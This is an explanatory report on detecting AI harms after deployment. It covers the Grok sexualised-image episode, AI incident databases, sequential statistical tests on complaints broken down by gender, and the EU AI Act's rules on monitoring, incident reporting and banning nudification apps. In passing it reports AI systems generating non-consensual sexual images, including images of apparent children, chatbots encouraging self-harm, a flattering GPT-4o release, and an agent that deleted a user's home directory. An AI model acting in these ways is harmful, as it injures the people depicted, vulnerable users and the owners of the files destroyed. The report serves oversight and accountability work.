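X and xAI had access to better evidence than any outsider. The earliest signal was the number of images Grok produced, which rose from about 35,000 a day to almost 490,000. A simple hourly count would have shown the rise, but a successful product launch produces the same curve. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. A jump in volume is a good reason to look at what people are making, but it isn't enough to justify a halt.

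Checking a sample of Grok's images would have taken xAI very little time. During the 11 days that CCDH studied, Grok made about 290 images a minute, or 1,000 in less than four minutes. At CCDH's rates, a random 1,000 would have contained about 650 sexualised images and five of apparent children. Even at the much lower rate in Bouchaud's sample, 2,000 images would have had a 95% chance of including at least one young woman or girl in minimal attire. The Times used AI models to screen more than half a million images, so xAI could have screened a few thousand every hour.

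The companies also had the prompts and the original photographs, which CCDH lacked. They could have counted how often someone asked Grok to edit a picture that another person had posted, and how often the result was more revealing than the original. Together, these counts are a reasonable proxy for missing consent. Unlike most comparisons between women and men, they don't require knowing or guessing the user's gender.

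Outside groups also raised warnings early. On 31 December the AI-detection company Copyleaks conservatively counted roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the part of Grok's output it observed, according to Indicator. CCDH later estimated an average of 190 sexualised images a minute, using a broader definition. A company relying on the first outside count could have greatly underestimated the scale of the problem. According to Bouchaud, Grok's own account had publicly acknowledged the abuse by 2 January.

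X could have paused only the editing of photographs of people, while still letting users ask Grok questions and generate images from text. A mistaken pause of a day or two would have annoyed some users, but each day without a pause added an average of about 270,000 sexualised images, including about 2,100 of apparent children, by CCDH's estimates. Pausing editing at the end of 2 January could have prevented up to 1.6 million of the 3 million images. The true number would be lower, because CCDH's total also includes images that users created from text alone.

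For images of children, a sensible rule would be to pause editing after one confirmed case until engineers had fixed the fault. For images of adults, the company could set a limit in advance on the share of edits that make someone else's picture more revealing. Someone on duty would need the authority to enforce both rules, even during a record week for traffic. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small would have struggled to staff a holiday week, and even more to overrule an owner who was promoting the feature himself.

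## Finding patterns in reports from the people affected

Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. Many other harms leave no public trace, and outsiders learn of them only when the people affected tell someone, such as a journalist, the company, a public agency or strangers online. Each of these channels picks up some kinds of harm far more easily than others.

### How a harm becomes an entry

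The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Its sources are mainly news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Anyone can submit an article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds evidence about one they already have. Under the database's guide, editors should name the system's developer, its deployer and whoever suffered the harm.

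Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of them pass on articles they come across. The database therefore depends on what a small group of people happens to read.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds and classifies incidents and hazards using software instead of contributors and editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated events. Another model writes a summary and adds labels, such as the type of harm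 and the people affected.

The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. The incident count overstates the number of separate events, because an article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, and some entries describe a general problem. The OECD therefore doesn't necessarily find six times as many harmful events as the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

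People can also complain directly to a company or agency. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks and lenders to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this process focuses on resolving each complaint, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same data. US health agencies, by contrast, run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to find patterns, looking for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

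| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an entry | A contributor, usually with an article | Software that scans the news | Usually the person affected |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models | The company or agency |
| What one entry covers | An event or a cluster of events | A group of news articles | One person's experience |
| Number of people exposed | Usually unknown | Usually unknown | Often known to the company |

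Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI product, analyses them together and acts on the results. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents.

### Why news-based records miss diffuse harm

A harm has to pass six steps to enter a database of this kind, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

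Losses compound from step to step. If half of the remaining cases made it through each of six steps, the database would contain one case in 64. If only 40% did, it would contain about one in 244. A group that found every step slightly harder could therefore have almost four times as many missing cases for each one recorded.

A woman can't report a harm she doesn't know about, such as never being shown a job advertisement or having a fall left out of her care summary. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to best capture dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking individuals and to miss slow harms spread across many people, especially where nobody has the money to bring a claim.

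A diffuse harm can still appear in the monitor if someone writes a report about it. The OECD's entry *AI-Generated Deepfakes and Online Abuse Drive Women from Public Life* summarises a UN Women report on the abuse of women journalists, activists and human rights defenders around the world. Its labels correctly list women among those affected, but it adds only one to the total, the same as an entry about a single car crash.

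Editors of incident databases can find it hard to divide a widespread harm into separate entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one incident or a separate incident for every family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. A gender-biased translation tool raises the same difficulty because it can repeat an error for any number of users.

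The number of entries also doesn't reliably show whether a harm is growing. It can rise because a system has become more harmful, because more people use it or because journalists have become more interested. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides coverage into 14 themes. It finds that some have gained attention relative to others, some come and go, and some have declined, though a theme can lose coverage while the harm continues unchanged.

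Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate changes in harm from changes in use for conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using OpenAI's published rates and estimates of user numbers, they calculated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%.

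Both totals of harmful conversations are probably too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases. The direction of change is more believable, though still uncertain. In the researchers' own model, the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen was only 59%.

### Testing whether one group is over-represented

Complaints about a single system allow a more precise comparison, because the company or agency often knows who uses it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed to the system, called its base rate. If women are 50% of users and file 65% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.3.

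Reports arrive one at a time, and a monitor wants to raise the alarm as soon as there is strong enough evidence of a disparity. But an ordinary significance test is designed to be run once, on a fixed number of reports. If the risk of a false alarm is 5% for one test, it rises to about 19% when the monitor tests ten times at regular intervals as reports accumulate. A monitor who kept testing indefinitely would eventually raise a false alarm.

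Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the monitor checks the reports. One of them works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a score of 1, raises it after each report from the group and lowers it after every other report. The changes are sized so that the score does not rise on average if the group files no more than its expected share of reports. In that case, a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20.

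Consider an invented chatbot. Women are half of its users and file 65 of the first 100 reports of a particular harm. The monitor multiplies the score by 1.2 for each report from a woman and by 0.8 for each other report. If women filed half the reports, the average multiplier would be exactly 1. After 100 reports, the score is:

1.2^65 × 0.8^35 ≈ 57

The score has passed the alarm level of 20, so there is strong evidence that women file more than half of the reports. But this doesn't establish that they experience the harm more often. Suppose women are 1.5 times as likely as men to report the harm when they experience it. Women would then file 60% of the reports even if the harm were equally common in both groups.

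The old multipliers would now be misleading, because the score would tend to climb without any difference in harm. For an expected share of 60%, bets of the same size give multipliers of 1.16 and 0.76:

1.16^65 × 0.76^35 ≈ 1.04

The score ends almost where it began, so 65 reports out of 100 are no longer strong evidence. Women may still experience the harm more often. If their true share of reports is 65%, the harm is about 1.24 times as common among women as among men. But confirming such a small gap would take roughly 570 reports on average, even with the best multipliers. If the expected share were 50%, it would take only about 74 with the original multipliers.

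Dai and colleagues give a general rule for this adjustment:

relative risk ≥ β / b

Here β is the factor by which the group is over-represented among reports, and b is the largest factor by which its ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. If a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports and b is 1.25, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The monitor can't determine b from the reports alone, so it has to estimate b from other evidence or assume a value.

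The base rate can be wrong too. Women's estimated share of ChatGPT's users grew so quickly that a monitor using the January 2024 figure in July 2025 would have found women over-represented in reports by a factor of 1.4, even if they reported exactly as often as men. There may be no base rate for non-binary people, even when a complaint form lets them state their gender.

Testing many groups requires a higher alarm level, so Dai and colleagues multiply the level by the number of groups. A monitor testing 20 groups would need a score of 400 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. In the first version of the example, that would roughly double the reports needed, from 74 to 148.

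### Trials on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors had described individual cases in early 2021, and later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated base rates from vaccination records, and ran the tests on the reports in their original order.

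The study looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. An analysis of all patients together would have needed another step to find who was most at risk.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. Someone monitoring reports at the time would have had to choose myocarditis based on the early cases or test many side effects at once. Doctors who had heard about those cases might also have reported myocarditis in young men more often, which would have exaggerated the pattern.

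The mortgage trial used 2019 data from three of the largest US lenders. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income, and they divided applicants into 115 groups by sex, race and age. In one simulation, refused applicants with healthy debt levels were the most likely to report. In another they were the least likely, and in a third every refused applicant filed a report.

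With the threshold for over-representation at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the simulation. The groups it flagged first had a true rate of harmful refusals 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. Raising the threshold to 1.8, which allows for larger differences in reporting behaviour, delayed the first alarm until between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

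A faster test with a weaker statistical guarantee can flag groups that complain a lot but are hardly worse off. At a threshold of 1.6, when applicants with healthy finances were the least likely to report, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 1.05 times that of all applicants. Even a correct alarm would not prove that a lender discriminated, because a healthy debt ratio is only one of the things that make someone a good credit risk.

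### When people don't report

Differences in reporting can hide a harm as well as exaggerate one. If a system has equal numbers of female and male users, and a harm affects women twice as often but women report it half as readily, both groups will file the same number of reports and the test will show no difference between them.

Dai, Raji and colleagues note that people may not report a harm if they don't know where to report it or if they find the process burdensome. Victims of sexual images may also feel ashamed or expect no help.

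A monitor can estimate under-reporting by asking people who haven't complained, as Spain's official survey did for partner violence. A chatbot provider could survey a random sample of users about a particular harm and ask those affected whether they had told the company. If 2% of users had experienced the harm, a survey of 10,000 would reach about 200 of them, enough to reveal a large difference in how likely women and men were to report it.

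Organised campaigns can flood a reporting system with complaints. Requiring proof for every report would reduce false ones, but it would also discourage people who have no record of what happened. Checking a random sample of reports is less burdensome and lets the monitor estimate how many are false.

### What people tell Reddit

People also describe harms on social media without reporting them to anyone. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after many users complained online. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that the complaints worked partly because the chatbot's replies were funny or shocking enough to spread. They contrast this case with Reddit threads from about the same time on "spiritual delusions" that seemed to develop over weeks of chatting. Those threads led to no comparably decisive public action.

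*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study, systematically searched Reddit for such accounts. The researchers collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 Reddit communities. They used a language model to select about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm from AI or serious worry about it. The model then extracted topics from these posts and grouped the topics into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an expert list.

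To check the filter, two researchers reviewed 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Its precision was 0.70, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept probably don't belong there. Its recall, the share of relevant posts it kept, was 0.97, but that figure depends on the sample having equal numbers of kept and rejected posts. The results imply that one of the 50 rejected posts described a harm. If the same were true of one in 50 of all rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall across the whole collection was closer to 0.8. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single post.

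Much of what remained was routine. The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, often alongside another harm, and 14% as psychological distress. Rowe and colleagues examined three subjects whose share of the posts had grown or jumped:

- Posts about the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026 as companies released more capable ones. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others complained that they couldn't tell what an agent had done.
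- Complaints about premature adoption of AI at work grew steadily. Employees described managers who ordered them to use tools without understanding the limits, leaving staff to correct the results.
- Grief over discontinued AI companions came in bursts. It accounted for about 8,500 posts, with peaks in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Smaller peaks followed changes at Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters.

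Grief peaked within days of the changes, much sooner than experts could have added it to a list of risks. The longer trends are less certain because the researchers chose the communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then looked back over the previous 16 months. Communities that had discussed a harm in early 2025 and then stopped were less likely to qualify, which could make concern seem to grow faster than it did.

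The study also found many posts about intimate deepfakes, which made up most of the largest subcategory of misleading and manipulated content. Some posters said they had been targeted after a widely used AI tool added a feature for undressing people in photographs. The study does not name the tool, but the description fits Grok. Other posts discussed how such tools affected people struggling with pornography addiction, so the size of the subcategory is not a count of victims.

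Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Having fewer women than men might not by itself hide a gendered harm. Suppose a harm is three times as common among women as among men, and everyone who suffers it is equally likely to post. If women were 30% of users, the site would have only 20% fewer posts about the harm than a site of the same size with equal numbers of women and men.

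Women are probably less likely to post about intimate deepfakes. A woman may not want to draw attention to sexual images of herself, even anonymously, or may not know that they exist. Older women receiving care are also unlikely to describe a faulty summary on Reddit. The study can therefore alert a monitor to a harm, but a lack of posts is weak evidence that a harm is rare.

Researchers also cannot use this dataset to test whether women are over-represented. The model recorded six features of each post, including who suffered the harm and how serious it seemed, but not the author's gender. Guessing gender from anonymous usernames would be even less reliable than guessing it from first names. Companies that analyze their own logs often don't know users' gender either, but they can ask.

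### After an alarm

After an alarm, investigators must first confirm that the harm is real. They can read a random sample of reports, remove duplicates and check that the base rate is current. They should then measure the harm in a way that doesn't depend on who complains. For a tool that writes care notes, they could run a gender-swap test. For a hospital model, they could compare missed cases among women and men.

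If the harm could be serious, the company should warn people or restrict the system before it finishes investigating. A hospital that suspects its model is missing sepsis in women can tell doctors not to rule out sepsis just because there was no alert. The warning does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

Finding the cause of a pattern usually requires the company's own records. Its staff can check whether reports rose after an update, or whether they come mostly from one country, language or type of use. Reports should therefore include the date and, where possible, the version of the system. Without these details, staff might blame the model for a problem that began when the company changed the model's instructions or attracted new users.

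The company should tell the people who complained what it found. It should also look for people who suffered the same harm but didn't report it. If affected women report half as often as affected men, contacting only those who complained would miss a larger share of the affected women than of the affected men. A public notice can reach some of the people who didn't report. For harms such as refused loans, the company can also search its records and review the decisions.

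How a harm can be corrected depends on who runs the reporting system. Dai, Raji and colleagues explain that a developer can restore an earlier version, while a hospital can change how its staff use a tool and press the supplier to fix it. An outside group has to rely on publicity or legal action. In 2021 Mozilla used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube's algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching, and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result. Some authorities can go further, for example by requiring incident reports.

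A correction should also prevent the harm from recurring. The AI Incident Database's guidance on company responses criticises a Facebook statement that described how the company had contained and fixed a problem but not how it would prevent another.

After a fix, the monitor should start a new score at 1, because the old one still includes reports from before the change. A fall in complaints is weak evidence that the fix worked, since people may have given up reporting or stopped using the product. The company should repeat the direct measurement that confirmed the harm, with separate results for women and men.

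## The EU's rules on monitoring, incident reports and bans

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes some post-deployment monitoring a legal duty. Its main monitoring rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must monitor how its system performs, and the deployer must warn of problems. The provider must then report serious incidents and correct the fault. If it doesn't, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, can intervene. As of December 2026, most of this process is not yet working.

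### Which rules apply in December 2026

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect. It postponed the core rules on high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
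| Provider's monitoring plan and incident reports | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| Definition of high-risk, deployers' duties and corrective action, for recruitment and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
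| Deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The omnibus did not change the start date for monitoring and incident reports, but it postponed the article that defines a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. A provider can therefore argue that it has nothing to monitor yet. Article 111 strengthens that argument. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin from everything in the Act except the bans, unless their design later changes significantly. Those systems include every recruitment tool on sale today.

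This exemption is badly suited to emergent harm. A model can become unfair to women because applicants or jobs have changed, even if its design has not, so its provider might never come under the monitoring rules. The omnibus does not settle whether retraining the model would count as a significant change and bring it under the Act. A provider who fears that it would has a reason not to retrain a model that has become unfair.

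Public authorities have longer to comply but are not permanently exempt. If VioGén counts as a high-risk AI system, which is disputed, Spain's interior ministry would have until August 2030, 23 years after police began using the system.

The Commission's guidance is late too. The Act required guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version. For the monitoring plan, the omnibus replaced a binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of recruitment tools would have three months to use it before the postponed rules begin.

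### From a monitoring plan to a recall

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The provider can match the effort to the risk and gather data from deployers or other sources. The article doesn't require separate results for women and men. It also exempts sensitive operational data held by police, which in a system like VioGén could include the records a monitor would most need.

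The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

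The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful harm to people in several EU countries. The first report may be incomplete.

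Article 20 requires a provider to bring a non-compliant system into line with the Act, disable it, withdraw it or recall it. However, under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before investigating an incident in any way that alters the system and could hide the cause. Retraining the model immediately might remove both the fault and the evidence of what caused it. It would be safer to switch the system off, notify the authority and keep a copy of the old version with its logs and training data.

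The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a withdrawal or recall. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. These bodies can ask the authority for the provider's documentation. Since the omnibus, the authority must obtain it from the company where necessary.

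Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because injuries are reported under the separate rules on devices. If a sepsis model missed more cases in women than in men, reports of the injuries and of the discrimination could therefore go to different officials.

### A recruitment tool that gradually rejects more women

Suppose a company sells a tool for screening job applications to 40 employers, each of which receives applications from ten qualified women and ten qualified men a month. At launch, the tool passes 60% of each group. The men's rate holds, but the women's rate falls by one percentage point every month, perhaps because the provider keeps retraining the tool on recruiters' choices. After a year, the tool passes 48% of qualified women and has rejected 312 more of them than it would have at the original rate.

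The evidence is scattered:

| | Has | Probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Scores from all 40 employers and a record of each version | Applicants' sex and interview results |
| Employer | Applications, interview results and perhaps applicants' sex | Other employers' results |
| Applicant | Her own application and a rejection | Any information about other applicants |

Recruiters interview only the people the tool passes, so an employer would have to review a random sample of the rest. A hospital would have to do the same with patients its model did not flag.

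Even then, one employer would see very little. In the second half of the year, it would find that the tool passed about 36 of 60 qualified men and 30 of 60 qualified women. A tool that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance about three times in ten. If the employer had deleted its logs after the minimum six months, it would also have lost the figures from launch, when there was no gap. Keeping monthly totals for women and men would preserve those figures without keeping anyone's application.

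The provider could detect the decline much sooner by combining the employers' results. In months four to six, the tool would pass about 55% of 1,200 qualified women and 60% of 1,200 qualified men. If the tool passed qualified women and men at equal rates, a gap this large against women would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred three-month periods.

At that point the tool may already be breaking the EU's ban on indirect sex discrimination, which applies even without intent. The duty to report is narrower, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a breach as reportable only if it would "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". (The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.) Its example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. The invented tool doesn't exclude women altogether,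 since it still passes almost half of the qualified ones, and the draft sets no number for "large scale". A provider could plausibly decide that 312 women at 40 employers didn't meet that threshold.

The decline might also not count as a malfunction. Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it does not achieve the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the documentation stated that the tool would pass 60% of qualified women, a rate of 48% would clearly be a malfunction. If it gave only a single figure for all applicants, the shortfall would be half as large.

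The hardest problem is the deadline, which runs from the day the provider becomes aware of a serious incident. In this case there is no such day, because each month looks almost the same as the one before. A provider that never compared women with men might never become aware of an incident, and Article 72 is worded so vaguely that it would be difficult to prove the provider should have made the comparison.

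A provider could solve this by writing a trigger into its monitoring plan. It could, for example, treat a gap of five percentage points over any three months as a suspected incident, and count the day it found the gap as the day it became aware. The invented tool would have about an even chance of meeting that trigger by the end of month six and would very probably meet it by month nine. The Commission could include such triggers in its 2027 template, although a voluntary template would affect only the providers willing to use it.

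Even after the provider had found the gap, it might not know which deadline applied. If the tool harmed women in several countries, the breach might count as widespread, and the provider would then have to report it within two days. But the draft's examples of the collective interests involved are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, not equal treatment.

### When a company may use personal data to detect bias

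The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and several other subjects, but not to data about sex or gender. An employer can therefore record applicants' sex and compare results by sex under the ordinary rules, which still require a lawful purpose and secure storage.

Other gender-related facts receive special protection. Pregnancy is health data, and information that someone is transgender may reveal medical treatment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can also be protected if they reveal sexual orientation indirectly, as a partner's name can. An employer would need a special legal basis to check whether its tool was rejecting pregnant women, lesbian women or women from ethnic minorities.

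Before the omnibus, the Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use specially protected data to find and correct bias. Article 4a of the omnibus text extended this to deployers, and to other AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary, and the company must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

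A company checking for drift should find it easy to explain why synthetic data are not enough, because applicants invented at launch cannot show how real applicants have changed since. The ban on sharing is harder to comply with, because the employer may hold the data on ethnicity while the provider holds the model. The employer would then have to do the comparison itself and send the provider only totals large enough that nobody could identify a person from them.

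In a joint opinion in January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities recommended clear limits on the permission's scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports. Their caution is reasonable, because a leaked list of applicants' sexual orientations would do great damage. But for deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4a permits the use of such data but explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias, so a company that prefers not to know about bias can choose not to use the data.

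### General-purpose models and large platforms

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules because developers can build many products on them. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

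The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning finished products, not for the models inside them. The Commission relies on guidelines and a voluntary code of practice to fill the gap. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

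Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these providers, evaluate their models and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the first test of these powers concerns safety incidents at AI laboratories. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic by late November.

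That case began with incidents the companies could describe and date. A model that gave women slightly worse advice than men would produce no such incidents, so its provider might have nothing to report.

With some exceptions, the omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems built on the provider's own model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. The Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint outside auditors, order access to a system and require the company to preserve data. It can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate.

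These powers could give regulators the evidence that researchers lacked when they tested Facebook's job ads from outside. The Act's high-risk list covers systems for targeting job ads, but the delay and the exemption for older systems apply to them too. The process can also be slow, as the AI Office has up to four months to reply when a national authority asks it to act, whereas Grok made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks.

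### The ban on nudification systems

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 did not list apps that undress people in photographs among its banned practices, although such apps had existed for about five years. The omnibus added them in July 2026, six months after the Grok episode. In the preamble, the EU justifies the change by citing the "widespread use" of these systems since the Act's adoption, and describes the images as sexual violence, "in particular" against women. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

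It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- It offers a system intended for making such material.
- It offers a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

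The second case matters most for general image generators, whose providers can truthfully claim they never intended the abuse. The preamble suggests safeguards such as removing harmful training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, including the risk from foreseeable attempts to get around them. Providers of systems meant to make intimate images must have a reliable way to collect proof of consent.

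The duty to correct misuse in effect requires providers to respond to evidence that emerges after release. Unlike Article 72, it doesn't depend on the postponed definition of high-risk systems, so it already applies. A provider that tested its filters only at launch and ignored reports of new ways to bypass them would be taking a serious legal risk.

The ban would still miss many of the images that caused the outcry over Grok. It excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, such as most pictures of women in bikinis. Lawmakers said the limits protect freedom of expression, and a wider ban could have applied to clothing retailers' virtual fitting rooms. But retailers could get their customers' consent, so lawmakers could have extended the ban to sexualised images of people in underwear without banning those services.

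People who use these systems break the rule only if they are deployers and use them in order to make the banned material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If a student at home uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image, national criminal law therefore covers the student's conduct, and the AI Act covers the company that supplied the app.

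### The first days of enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers, except where the AI Office is in charge, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the law, said victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image, but "now we are stopping it at source".

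NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted with deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the research for the Parliament's Green members, found that the ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU.

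The first-day check shows that most of these sites did not comply voluntarily, though their operators had known the date since July. It cannot show that the ban has failed, because authorities had had no time to investigate. A fair test would repeat the count every month and include new sites, since operators can reopen under another name. The 6 million EU visits would be a better baseline than the number of sites online, because a site can stay up while blocking European users. The number of visits doesn't measure the number of victims, though, because one person may return many times and make images of several women.

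The Commission's first known step was to send Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of such tools. This is a sensible start because a site's operator may be anonymous or far away, while regulators can reach app stores and advertising networks. National authorities may need longer. Ireland's AI Office, which will deal with many large technology companies, was only five months old.

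### Objections from feminist lawyers and from industry

Feminist legal critics object that the AI Act barely mentions gender, and they are largely right. The preamble refers to gender equality, but the clearest reference in the articles is in Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Articles 26, 72 and 73, which set out the duties to monitor and report, mention neither sex nor gender. Even the nudification ban is worded neutrally, and only the preamble identifies women as the main victims.

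The usual reply is that a ban on sex discrimination in the AI Act would add little, because EU equality law already prohibits it in employment and in access to goods and services, and the Act builds on that law. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of equality law, and the Commission's draft twice gives gender as an example.

This reply shows that discrimination by an AI system is illegal, but not that anyone would detect it. Equality law depends heavily on complaints, and the women the hypothetical tool rejected had no reason to complain. The AI Act could have supplied the evidence by requiring providers to monitor results by sex. The critics are therefore right about the monitoring rules, because naming gender in them would have changed what companies must measure.

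Many terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised this. The draft guidance only partly addresses the criticism, and several of its lists still end in empty brackets. Companies also feared having to report the same incident under several laws, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The draft reduces duplicate reporting in finance, critical infrastructure and medical devices, where companies with equivalent duties under other laws report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act.

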